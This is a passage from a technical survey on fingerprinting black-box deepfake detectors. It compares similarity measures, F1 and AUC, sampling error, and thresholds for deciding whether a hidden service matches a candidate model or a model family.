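There is also evidence that real detectors differ within a class. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) compares which AI-made images several detectors caught and leaves out the real photographs. This removes the effect of the true label, much as class-centring does. Two of the detectors caught 169 and 168 of 200 images, but one caught ten images that no other detector caught, and the other caught three such images. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) describes two deepfake detectors with AUCs of 91.3% and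 90%, whose averaged scores reached 94%. Averaging could not have raised the AUC if the two detectors had ranked the videos identically.

It is less certain how much of this difference follows model families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that errors are less correlated on average between models from different families than within the same family. However, the two distributions overlap substantially once the models are matched for size, so a pair with a fairly high correlation could be related or unrelated.

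A further correction would subtract from each image's score the average score that all the candidates gave that image. This would remove much of the shared difficulty as well as the effect of the true label. A related fix has worked for language models, where a few positions with unusually large values can dominate the cosine similarity of internal representations (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*). Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every position to have mean 0 and variance 1, which brought the similarities between words closer to human judgements. There seems to be no test of subtracting the average from detectors' scores.

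### What each measure ignores

An operator can change the reported scores without changing the model. For example, many developers recalibrate a detector by passing its scores through an increasing function, so that about 80% of the images scored 0.80 are fake. This changes the scores but keeps the images in the same order. A good similarity measure should not be affected by such changes, but should still distinguish between different models.

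Klabunde and colleagues say that comparisons of classifier outputs generally don't have to allow for such changes, because outputs have a fixed meaning. This assumption is reasonable in a laboratory where every model returns class probabilities, but less safe for commercial detectors, whose operators may each define and calibrate their scores differently.

The table compares U with A, with B, and with a recalibrated version of itself in which the operator squares every score.

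| Measure | Changes it ignores | U and A | U and B | U and U squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Scaling | 0.998 | 0.753 | 0.977 |
| Class-centred cosine | Shift and scaling | 0.998 | −0.50 | 0.949 |
| Pearson correlation | Shift and scaling | 0.999 | 0.255 | 0.974 |
| Spearman correlation | Any increasing recalibration | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | None of these | 0.11 | 1.05 | 0.37 |
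| Labels that agree | Any change that moves no score across the threshold | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

A shift adds the same amount to every score, and scaling multiplies every score by the same positive number. Spearman correlation ranks the scores within each vector and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding scores, so a smaller value means a closer match.

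By most of these measures, A is closer to U than U's own recalibrated scores are. An outsider who used Euclidean distance might reject the right model because the operator had recalibrated its scores. Spearman correlation avoids this mistake, but it is also 1 for A, so on these six images it cannot distinguish the same model from a similar one. With hundreds of images, two different detectors are very unlikely to rank them all in the same order.

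Pearson and Spearman correlation both include the effect of the true label. An outsider can remove this effect by computing the Spearman correlation separately for the fakes and for the real images, then averaging the two. In the example, the average is 1 for A and −0.5 for B, and no increasing recalibration can change either value. This average is probably the best default for a service whose calibration is unknown. Its main weakness is ties, which are common if the service rounds its scores heavily or gives many images the same extreme score.

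Euclidean distance is still useful when the outsider expects an exact copy with the same settings, because the distance should then be almost zero and any recalibration would increase it. Dividing each vector by its length first removes this advantage. As Dziedzic and colleagues show, the distance between two vectors of length 1 is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos(a,b))}$, so it ranks the candidates exactly as cosine similarity does.

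*Explaining Without Forgetting* (2026) provides a real example in which scores are more informative than labels. It describes a system that connects an existing deepfake detector to a language model, which explains the verdict, and compares the combined system's answers with the detector's own. One of the detectors, LAA-Net, is poorly calibrated at a threshold of 0.5. The combined system gave the same label as LAA-Net in only 67% to 84% of cases, but the Spearman correlation between their scores was 0.72 to 0.91.

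Training the combined system a different way gave much lower correlations with LAA-Net, between 0.36 and 0.64. So a detector can be part of a system and still be hard to recognise from the system's scores.

### Comparing labels alone

If the service returns only labels, the simplest measure is the share of images on which two detectors agree. Klabunde and colleagues note that two very accurate models cannot disagree much, so this share needs a correction. One correction compares the disagreement $d$ with the lowest and highest values that the two error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ allow:

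$$\frac{d-|e_1-e_2|}{\min(e_1+e_2,1)-|e_1-e_2|}.$$

The two detectors in the previous section's example, each 95% accurate, could disagree on at most 10% of images. They disagree on 8%, so their corrected disagreement is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they agree on 92% of images. U and B each mislabel two of the six images and disagree on four, which is the maximum, so their corrected disagreement is 1.

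Another common correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each model uses each label, without considering which labels are correct. This makes it too generous to accurate models. Suppose two detectors are each right about 90% of the fakes and 90% of the real images, in a set with equal numbers of both, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of the images. Each calls half of the images fake, so $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.64, even though the detectors are unrelated.

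*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), which compares language models' answers across languages, gives an even smaller example. Two models answer six questions, get the same five right, and give different wrong answers to the sixth. Their kappa is 0.71, although they never give the same wrong answer.

Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, corrects for accuracy instead. It uses the same formula, but $p_o$ is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the value expected from their accuracies:

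$$p_e=\mathrm{acc}_1\,\mathrm{acc}_2+(1-\mathrm{acc}_1)(1-\mathrm{acc}_2).$$

For the two unrelated detectors, $p_e$ is 0.82 and the error consistency is 0. In the six-image example, the error consistency is 1 between U and A and −0.5 between U and B, the same values as the class-centred Spearman correlation.

For three of the detectors in *Explaining Without Forgetting*, kappa between the detector and the combined system was 0.67 to 0.98. The lowest value is only slightly above the 0.64 that two unrelated detectors could reach. The shared mistakes are much better evidence that the two systems are related. On new datasets, the combined system repeated 82% to 98% of the detector's wrong verdicts, but was wrong about at most 13% of the videos that the detector had classified correctly. Some videos may be hard for both systems, which could explain part of that gap, but hardly all of it.

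Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, extends error consistency to use probabilities instead of labels, which treat scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as opposites and scores of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same. CAPA replaces the observed agreement with the chance that two models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. It then subtracts the agreement expected given the average probability that each model assigns to the correct answer.

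CAPA was designed to measure how far language models share mistakes, and it suits that purpose better than identification. In the six-image example, CAPA is −0.16 for U and B and 0.27 for U and A, but only 0.33 for U compared with itself. Even an exact copy can get a low value because two random draws from the same uncertain model often differ. An outsider who expected a perfect match to give 1 would reject the copy.

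### Comparing how far the scores move

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelDiff*, avoid comparing outputs directly. Their method for finding out whether one model reuses another, also called ModelDiff, uses pairs of images. Each pair consists of an ordinary image $x_i$ and a slightly altered version $x_i'$. For a model $f$, the method measures the distance between its two outputs,

$$v_i=\mathrm{dist}\big(f(x_i),f(x_i')\big),$$

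and collects these distances in a list called the decision distance vector. The similarity of two models is the cosine similarity of their decision distance vectors.

In another made-up example, a suspected detector, a modified copy of it and an unrelated detector each score three pairs:

| Pair | Suspected detector | Modified copy | Unrelated detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 → 0.30 | 0.92 → 0.32 | 0.97 → 0.90 |
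| 2 | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.88 → 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.10 → 0.70 | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.05 → 0.15 |

On the three ordinary images alone, the unrelated detector has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the suspected one. If the distance is the size of the change in score, the decision distance vectors are (0.65, 0.10, 0.60) for the suspected detector, (0.60, 0.15, 0.55) for the copy and (0.07, 0.53, 0.10) for the unrelated detector. The cosine similarity with the suspected detector's vector is then 0.998 for the copy but 0.33 for the unrelated detector. Adding a constant to every score would not change the decision distance vectors, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

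The method depends on good alterations. Li and colleagues look for small changes that move the suspected model's output as far as possible and produce varied outputs across the set. If they have the model's weights, they can calculate which changes to make. Otherwise, they change randomly chosen pixels and keep the changes that help.

The ModelDiff paper tested its method on 144 pairs of image classifiers in which one model reused another through fine-tuning, pruning, quantization or some other method. A result counted as correct if the related pair was more similar than all 71 unrelated pairs in its comparison group. ModelDiff was correct for 132 pairs (91.7%). It was wrong for all 12 pairs in which the copy was a new model with a different architecture, trained on the original's answers.

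In tests on the 84 simplest cases of reuse, using only ordinary images reduced the number of correct results to 61% of its usual level. Without access to either model's weights, the method was correct 70% to 80% of the time after 20,000 to 60,000 rounds of random changes to the images. More rounds made it worse because the altered images began to affect unrelated models in the same way.

ModelDiff did less well in a later comparison by Godinot and colleagues. With 100 queries, it recognised all the fine-tuned copies and 94% of the pruned ones, but only 14% of copies trained on the original's labels. The group's own simple test based on mistakes recognised 46% of those. ModelDiff was also one of the methods that got worse with more queries.

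ModelDiff's main advantage is that the two models don't need to have the same classes. Li and colleagues used it to compare 35 models from Android apps with MobileNetV2, a public image classifier. Those with "MobileNet" in their file names tended to be closest to it, although there was no independent record of where the models came from. An outsider could likewise compare a detector that returns one number with a public backbone that returns 1,000. This advantage disappears when both models are detectors, and the method still takes two queries per entry and requires new altered images for each suspected model.

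### Mutual information

Maho and colleagues needed a measure for services that return class names without scores. They chose one based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one model's answer reduces the uncertainty about another's. If $Z$ is the black box's answer to a random image and $Y$ is the candidate's, the mutual information is

$$I(Z,Y)=\sum_{z,y}P(z,y)\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)P(y)}.$$

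The outsider estimates each probability by counting how often the answers occur in the probe set. The distance between the models is then

$$D=1-\frac{I(Z,Y)}{\min(H(Z),H(Y))},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of one model's answers. Dividing by the smaller entropy keeps the distance between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the two models always answer alike and 1 if their answers are statistically independent.

Before the calculation, Maho and colleagues reduce each answer to the position of the correct class in the list, or 0 if it is missing. They do this because an ordered list of five classes has far too many possible values to estimate their probabilities from a few hundred images. If the service returns a single class, each answer becomes either "right" or "wrong".

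For a detector, this simplification has much the same effect as class-centring. In the earlier example of two unrelated detectors that are each 90% accurate, $D$ is 0.68 if the outsider uses their raw labels, because both sets mostly match the true labels, but 1 if the outsider records only whether each answer is right or wrong.

One drawback of mutual information is that it ignores the direction of a relationship. In the six-image example, $D$ is correctly 0 for U and A. For U and B it is 0.73, below the value of 1 for independent detectors, even though U and B have no mistakes in common. Avoiding each other's mistakes is also a kind of statistical dependence, so it reduces $D$ just as sharing mistakes would. An outsider should therefore also check the error consistency to make sure the relationship is positive.

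The measure also assumes that unrelated models give independent answers. Images that are hard for every detector break this assumption and make unrelated detectors look more similar than they are.

Mutual information is useful for services that return a verdict with a confidence level such as "low" or "high", because these levels don't have to be numbers or match the candidate's levels. It also extends easily to model families. Maho and colleagues define the distance to a family as the smallest distance to any of its variants in the database, since a heavily modified model may be closer to a mildly modified one than to the original.

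### Which measures worked best on random inputs

Farmahinifarahani and Lopes ran the 1,037 comparisons in *Black Boxes, White Noise* with each of three measures: Spearman correlation, the overlap between labels, and canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the weighted combinations of the two models' outputs that correlate most strongly. When each detector returns a single number, there is nothing to combine, so CCA gives the absolute value of the Pearson correlation.

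For Spearman and CCA, two models counted as similar if the correlation was at least 0.2, dissimilar if it was at most 0.1, and undecided in between. Undecided cases counted as "not similar" in the results below. Precision is the share of pairs called similar that really were, and recall is the share of similar pairs that were called similar.

| Measure | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Undecided cases |
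|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 99% | 91% | 94% | 15 |
| Label overlap | 99% | 76% | 76% | 231 |
| CCA | 96% | 85% | 83% | 101 |

Spearman correlation and label overlap had the highest precision. Of the 565 pairs classified as similar using Spearman correlation, three were false positives, compared with four of 472 using label overlap. Label overlap also needed inputs balanced so that the reference model gave each label equally often.

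Telling mines from rocks in sonar signals was the only task with two classes, so it is the closest to a detector's task. Spearman correlation correctly classified 60 pairs as similar and left one undecided, while label overlap correctly classified only 25 and left 36 undecided. With two classes, chance alone produces 50% agreement, and a pair needed 90% to count as similar, so most pairs fell in between.

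These results favour using scores over labels, and ranks over raw scores. But the high precision is for recognising that two models share a task, and all the candidates in a database of deepfake detectors do. A correlation threshold of 0.2 would accept nearly all of them. Class-centring is meant to remove this kind of similarity.

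## What F1 and AUC reveal about a detector's identity

Developers usually summarize a detector's performance with one or two numbers, most often F1 and AUC. An outsider can calculate both from the score vectors or look them up in a published benchmark. Finding a candidate whose figures match the unknown service's is not enough to identify the model, because many different detectors perform equally well.

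F1 depends on a threshold. Let TP be the number of fakes that a detector flags at that threshold (true positives), FP the number of real images it flags (false positives) and FN the number of fakes it misses (false negatives). Precision is the share of flagged images that really are fake, TP/(TP + FP). Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of fakes that the detector flags, TP/(TP + FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

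$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

AUC needs no threshold. It is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate, the share of real images that the detector flags, as the threshold moves. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that this area is also the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. For $P$ fakes with scores $s_i$ and $N$ real images with scores $s_j$,

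$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[\mathbb{1}(s_i>s_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}(s_i=s_j)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts half.

### Different detectors with the same figures

In the six-image example, the unknown service U flags two of the three fakes and one of the three real images at a threshold of 0.5. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. It ranks eight of the nine fake–real pairs correctly, so its AUC is 8/9. The exception is a fake scored 0.40 and a real image scored 0.60. The table compares U with the two candidates and with itself after the operator squares every score.

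| | U | A | B | U squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images it gets wrong | Fake 3, Real 1 | Fake 3, Real 1 | Fake 1, Real 2 | Fake 3 |
| F1 at threshold 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Highest F1 at any threshold | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| AUC | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 |

B and U never make the same mistake, but they have the same F1 and AUC because B gives the fakes the same three scores as U in a different order, and likewise for the real images. F1 depends only on how many images of each class score above the threshold. AUC is calculated by comparing every fake's score with every real image's score, so reordering the scores within a class doesn't change it.

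For any probe set, rearranging the scores within a class changes neither F1 nor AUC. Three fake and three real images allow 36 such arrangements (3! × 3!), and 100 of each allow about $10^{316}$. The class-centred cosine does depend on the arrangement, which is why it was −0.50 for B and 0.998 for A.

F1 doesn't determine how many mistakes of each type a detector makes. On 100 fake and 100 real images, a detector that catches 90 fakes with 35 false alarms has an F1 of 0.80, and so does one that catches 70 fakes with five false alarms.

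### What changes F1 and AUC

The last column of the table shows the opposite problem. U squared is the same model as U but has a different F1 at a threshold of 0.5, because squaring lowers one real image's score from 0.60 to 0.36. Someone who matched detectors on F1 would reject the right model and keep B.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) shows how much F1 can vary for the same classifier. On a constructed set of 2,000 scores, F1 ranged from 0.515 to 0.738 as the threshold varied between 0.28 and 0.57. The share of positive examples had a much larger effect. A classifier that catches 80% of positives and correctly rejects 90% of negatives has an F1 of 0.842 if half of the examples are positive, but 0.016 if one in 1,000 is. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. The same set of answers gave 0.727 with one class as the positive and 0.984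 with the other.

An outsider with the scores can avoid the threshold problem by using the highest F1 each detector reaches at any threshold. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that strictly increasing recalibration does not change this value. The value still depends on the share of fakes, but that share is the same for every detector if they all score the same images.

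AUC does not change with the class balance or under any strictly increasing recalibration of the scores. When Baygin and colleagues reduced the share of positives from 50% to 1% by repeating each negative example 99 times, AUC stayed at 0.866. Rounding can change AUC because it can create ties. If the service rounded U's scores to 0 or 1, U's AUC would fall from 0.889 to 0.667.

*Anomaly Detection* (2021) recommends AUC over F1 for comparing published methods, because papers choose their F1 thresholds in different and often arbitrary ways. Its claim that AUC depends only on the model, not on the test set, holds for the ratio of fakes to real images but not for the choice of fakes. The detectors that Zhou and Wang tested, for example, did far better on some generators' fakes than on others'. Two published AUCs are therefore comparable only if they come from the same or very similar images.

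### What a gap can rule out

If the hidden detector has the same weights and input processing as a candidate, it will give the same scores to the same images and have the same AUC. A strictly increasing recalibration of the scores would not change the AUC. So a difference in AUC on the same images rules out the candidate as stored in the database, if the difference is larger than rounding or random noise in the scores could produce.

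A mismatch in AUC doesn't rule out the same weights with different input processing, since Zhou and Wang found that a single resizing step can change the AUC drastically. Before rejecting a candidate, an outsider should check its entries for other ways of preparing the images.

A gap between two detectors' scores also doesn't rule out a shared architecture. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, first tested 11 versions of seven detectors on unaltered images. One detector, built on the ResNet-50 network, had an AUC of 0.46 with its published weights and 0.99 after retraining on data from the same collection as the test images. If a hidden service had an AUC of 0.99 on these images, an outsider could rule out the published weights but not ResNet-50.

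Equal figures are much weaker evidence about a detector's identity than unequal ones. In the same benchmark, the ResNet-50 detector had an AUC of 0.46, and a very different detector, which judges patches of only 9 × 9 pixels, had an AUC of 0.45 with its published weights. Two of the retrained detectors tied at 0.99. Ties at the top are hard to avoid because AUC cannot go above 1 and developers all try to get as close to 1 as they can.

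Recalculating these figures is also safer than copying them. Eddoubi and colleagues list an accuracy of 0.02 and an F1 of 0.21 for the published ResNet-50 detector. These cannot both describe the same set of answers. If only 2% of the answers are correct, at most 2% of the images are true positives and 98% are errors, so F1 can be at most about 0.04. Either the two figures come from different thresholds or definitions, or one is wrong.

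### The sampling error of an AUC

An AUC measured on a few hundred images is an estimate of what the detector would achieve on all images of that kind. For equal numbers $n$ of fakes and real images, and an AUC of $\theta$, the formula that Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, attribute to Hanley and McNeil gives a standard error of about

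$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\theta}{2-\theta}+\frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}-2\theta^2\right)}.$$

With 200 fakes, 200 real images and an AUC of 0.90, the standard error is 0.016, so the 95% range is roughly 0.87 to 0.93. If an outsider compared this estimate with published AUCs for 30 candidates, measured on other images of the same kind and spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.95, about 12 candidates would fall inside the range. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

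The formula uses only the AUC and the number of images, so it works for published AUCs even when the raw scores haven't been released. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares it with DeLong's method, which does use the raw scores, on 40 sets of results from a program for screening molecules. The two methods agreed closely, and differed most on two sets that had only 8 and 16 positives.

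Scoring both detectors on the same images makes the comparison more precise. If a sample happens to contain unusually hard fakes, both AUCs will be too low, and much of the error will cancel when the outsider subtracts one from the other. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) takes account of this by including the correlation $r$ between the two AUC estimates. The standard error of the difference is

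$$SE_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2r\,SE_1SE_2}.$$

If both AUCs have a standard error of 0.016 and come from separate sets of images, $r$ is 0 and their difference has a standard error of 0.023, so a gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. If the AUCs come from the same images and $r$ is 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.010, and the same gap is about three standard errors.

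Emir and colleagues calculated how much this reduces the number of examples needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.82, a study using continuous scores needs 2,807 positives and as many negatives if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.3. At a correlation of 0.8, it needs 909 of each, or 68% fewer. With coarse ratings, such as a scale from 1 to 5, it needs 3,709 of each at a correlation of 0.3 and 1,899 at 0.8. A service that returns only "low", "medium" or "high" would also require more examples than one that returns continuous scores.

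Anyone with the raw scores can compare two AUCs with DeLong's method or a bootstrap test. The bootstrap test in the statistics package *pROC* resamples the examples with replacement, 2,000 times by default, and calculates the difference between the two AUCs each time. The spread of these differences estimates the standard error of the difference.

These tests check whether two detectors would differ in AUC on a larger set of similar images, which isn't quite the same as checking whether they are the same model. An exact copy with the same settings should have the same AUC on shared images, while a fine-tuned variant's AUC may truly differ. Finding no difference also doesn't show that two detectors are related. If B kept giving U's scores to the wrong images, U and B would have equal AUCs however many images they scored.

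### Profiles across groups of images

A single AUC doesn't show which images a detector is good at. An outsider can recover some of this detail by splitting the probe set by generator, subject or compression level and calculating an AUC for each group.

| Fakes in the test | Unknown service | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Generator 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
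| Generator 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| All three generators | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| All three, after heavy compression | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The first three rows use equal numbers of fakes and the same real images, so the fourth row is their average, and it cannot separate A from B. In the other rows, A is within 0.01 of the service, while B differs by as much as 0.21. Real detectors can differ this much too. Of the two scores that Zhou and Wang compared, one did better on BigGAN and the other on Midjourney, but their average AUCs over the two generators were 0.76 and 0.78.

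A profile is a coarse version of the score vector. Rearranging the fakes' scores within a group doesn't change the profile. If each group contained only one fake, a group's AUC would be the share of real images that scored below that fake, and the profile would reveal almost as much as the ranks of the individual fakes. Smaller groups also give noisier AUCs. For example, an AUC of 0.90 from 50 fakes and 50 real images has a standard error of 0.032.

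An outsider who has both score vectors should therefore compare them directly. Profiles are mainly useful when the only information about a candidate is a published table of results by generator. Even then, a similar profile may only mean similar training data. Eddoubi and colleagues suspect that many published detectors did badly on their images because the images differed so much from the ones used in training. Two detectors with different backbones, trained on fakes from the same generators, could easily do well and badly on the same generators.

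The compression rows can separate candidates well, but if the operator also compresses every image before scoring it, all of the service's rows will shift, and the right candidate may no longer match.

### Grading the matching method

Researchers also use AUC to evaluate the matching method itself. Each item is then a pair of models instead of an image. A pair is positive if its models are related, such as an original and its fine-tuned variant, and its score is the similarity the method assigns to it. An AUC of 0.95 means a random related pair gets a higher similarity than a random unrelated pair 95% of the time.

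Choosing a method by its AUC can be misleading. Suppose a test has 10 related pairs and 100 unrelated ones. Method X ranks nine related pairs above all the unrelated ones, and the tenth below them all. Method Y ranks five unrelated pairs at the top, then all ten related pairs, then the other 95 unrelated ones. The AUC is 0.90 for X and 0.95 for Y. But if the user can tolerate only one false match, a false-positive rate of 1%, X finds nine of the ten related pairs and Y finds none.

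AUC gives equal weight to all false-positive rates, including rates too high to be useful. At a rate of 10%, comparing a service with 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce about 100 false matches. The true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate is more informative because it describes the method at a setting someone might use.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) shows that F1 and AUC can disagree on real models. Its method, also called Stemma, tests whether one language model derives from another. The method picks 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong and counts how often the suspect model chooses the same wrong answers. The main rival, Model Provenance Testing, compares the next token (a word or part of a word) that two models produce after each of 5,000 prompts. The paper's evaluation used 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of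 models.

| Method | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Model Provenance Testing | 0.988 | 81.6% |
| Stemma | 0.965 | 89.8% |

When all the models received plain prompts, Model Provenance Testing ranked pairs better than Stemma overall. But with at most six false matches allowed, it found 80 of the 98 related pairs, and Stemma found 88. In a more realistic test, where many of the suspects received their prompts in a chat format, Model Provenance Testing's AUC fell to 0.556, while Stemma's stayed at 0.967. A matching method for detectors could be just as sensitive to input processing, so its evaluation should include several ways of preparing the images.

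Zhang, Safronov and Martin chose a low false-positive rate because a false claim about a model's origin can have serious legal and reputational consequences. Godinot and colleagues set theirs at 5% for a similar reason, and pointed out that fingerprinting has no theoretical guarantee about false alarms. Only tests on unrelated models can show how common false alarms are.

Such tests need many unrelated pairs. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models by their weights, reports a true-positive rate at 1% false positives from 90 unrelated pairs. Since 1% of 90 is less than one pair, the threshold must exclude every unrelated pair, so the most similar one alone sets it. Even with no false matches in 90 independent pairs, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%. These pairs also came from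 just 25 models, so they were not independent.

The choice of pairs also matters. Any method looks good when the unrelated models in a pair have little in common, so Zhang, Safronov and Martin included models with similar architectures and training but separate origins. For detectors, an equivalent pair would be two models with the same type of backbone and the same training images, trained separately from scratch.

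Among related pairs, some kinds of copy are much easier to recognise than others. All six methods that Godinot and colleagues compared recognised every exact copy, and five of them recognised every quantized copy. When the copy was a new model trained on the original's output probabilities, the six methods recognised between 46% and 81% of the copies. All six would score nearly perfectly on a test made up mostly of quantized copies, so it is better to report results for each kind of copy separately.

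A high AUC over pairs does not mean that a method can name the right model, because the related candidate has to beat the most similar unrelated one, not just a random one. With an AUC of 0.92 and ten independent unrelated candidates, it might come first as little as 43% of the time ($0.92^{10}$). *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders* (Radwan, 2026) reports such a gap for a method that compares the internal features of image networks. The method separated networks of the same family from unrelated ones with an AUC of 0.92, and near-duplicates with an AUC of 0.986, but it traced only four of eight derived networks to the right original. Some variants of EfficientNet-B0 looked closer to MobileNetV3, a different network with a similar design.

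## Deciding whether the closest candidate is a real match

Some candidate is always the closest, even if none of them is the real match. Before naming it, an outsider should check that its similarity to the service is above a threshold, set higher than the similarity usually found between unrelated detectors. If it is below the threshold, the answer is "none of these". The candidate's lead over the runner-up, called the margin, should also be clear.

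The made-up cases below use class-centred similarity, a threshold of 0.60 and a minimum margin of 0.10.

| Closest candidate | Runner-up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0.93 | B, 0.35 | A |
| A, 0.48 | B, 0.20 | None of these |
| A, 0.85 | A fine-tuned version of A, 0.82 | The family of A |
| A, 0.85 | B, 0.82 | Undecided between A and B |

In the second case, A's lead of 0.28 doesn't show a match, because A is no closer than an unrelated detector could be. The third case would look undecided if the outsider compared A with its own variant, so the margin should be measured against the best candidate from another family. In the last case, A and B have no recorded connection, but they may share a backbone or training data.

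### How large the margin has to be

A small lead may depend on which images the outsider chose. A correlation of $r$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of roughly $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n}$. With 200 images, that is about 0.020 for a correlation of 0.85 and 0.023 for one of 0.82. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.030, so a lead of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 images, the same lead would be about three standard errors. When both candidates score the same images, the errors partly cancel, so a bootstrap gives a better estimate than this formula.

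Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turn the margin into a formal test for finding the source of a language model. This is the method that the previous section compared with Stemma. It adds control models, which are models known not to be the source, and works as follows:

1. Send the same random prompts to the hidden model, the candidates and the controls.
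2. For each candidate and control, calculate the share of prompts on which it produces the same next token as the hidden model.
3. If a control has the highest share, answer "no".
4. Otherwise, test whether the closest candidate's share is significantly higher than that of every other candidate and control.

The last step runs many tests, so the method uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. With four comparisons and an overall error rate of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 1.25%, the second 1.67%, the third 2.5% and the largest 5%. On two benchmarks with more than 600 language models, the method had a precision of 90% to 95% and a recall of 80% to 90%.

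A significant margin shows only that one candidate is closer than the others. Unrelated candidates are never all equally close, and with enough inputs even a trivial difference between them becomes significant. The controls help only if there are enough of them. If a hidden model is unrelated to 50 candidates and 10 controls, and each is equally likely to be closest, a control will be closest only one time in six. An outsider therefore still needs a threshold.

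### Setting the threshold from unrelated pairs

The most direct way to set a threshold is to measure how similar unrelated detectors are on the same probe set. Forty detectors from separate developers form 780 pairs. For a false-match rate of about 1%, the outsider calculates the similarity of each pair and sets the threshold so that only the seven highest pass. Each detector is in 39 pairs, so one unusual detector could account for all seven.

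Maho and colleagues had much more data. They set their threshold for confirming a suspected model using 36,754 cases in which the suspicion was wrong, and allowed 5% of those cases to be wrongly confirmed.

The threshold is valid only for the probe set used to measure it. The class-centred similarity of two unrelated detectors typically varies by about ±0.1 from chance with 100 images and by ±0.045 with 500, so a threshold measured on 500 images would accept too many false matches in a test on 100. The right threshold also depends on how easy the images are. Maho and colleagues found that unrelated classifiers looked more alike on random images than on the most contested ones.

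A single threshold may also favor some candidates over others. Suppose candidate A has an average similarity of 0.55 to unrelated detectors because it makes very common mistakes, while candidate B averages 0.15, and both have a standard deviation of 0.08. If the service's similarity is 0.70 to A and 0.50 to B, the similarity to B is lower but more unusual, because it is 4.4 standard deviations above B's average, while the similarity to A is only 1.9 above A's. Comparing the service's similarity to each candidate with that candidate's similarities to unrelated detectors would correct for this, although estimating each average takes a fair number of detectors.

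### Searching many candidates

A false-match rate of 1% sounds low, but it applies to a single comparison. If an outsider compares a service with $N$ unrelated candidates, and each comparison independently has a false-match rate of $p$, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

For 50 candidates and a rate of 1%, this is $1-0.99^{50}$, or 39.5%. For 1,000 candidates, a false match is almost certain.

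The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable overall false-match rate by the number of comparisons. For an overall rate of 5% with 50 candidates, each comparison may have a rate of only 0.1%. The correction is valid even if the comparisons are not independent, but 780 unrelated pairs are too few to measure a rate of 0.1% accurately.

Calibrating the whole search at once is usually better. The outsider takes a known detector, removes it and its relatives from the database, searches the rest for the closest match and records its similarity. The outsider repeats this for every known detector, then sets the threshold so that only 5% of the recorded similarities pass. This accounts for the number of candidates and any dependence between them, but the outsider has to repeat the calibration whenever the database grows.

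This correction is still needed if the test is repeated on new images. Repeating the test can expose a match that was due to the particular images, but if two detectors from separate developers really make similar mistakes, they will do so on the new images too. A larger database is more likely to contain a detector that resembles the black box in this way despite coming from a different developer.

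Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* that comparing a hidden model with candidates one by one can work very poorly. They tested several existing methods, counting any positive comparison as a match. When the pool of candidates didn't contain the true source, all of these methods became less accurate as the pool grew. The reported recall for REEF, which compares models' internal representations, fell to about 0.1 with 50 candidates. The paper defines recall over models with a source in the pool, but it attributes the fall to unrelated models that REEF wrongly flagged. The figure therefore makes more sense as the share of unrelated models that REEF correctly matched to no candidate. If the comparisons were independent, a false-match rate of 4.5% per comparison would produce that figure.

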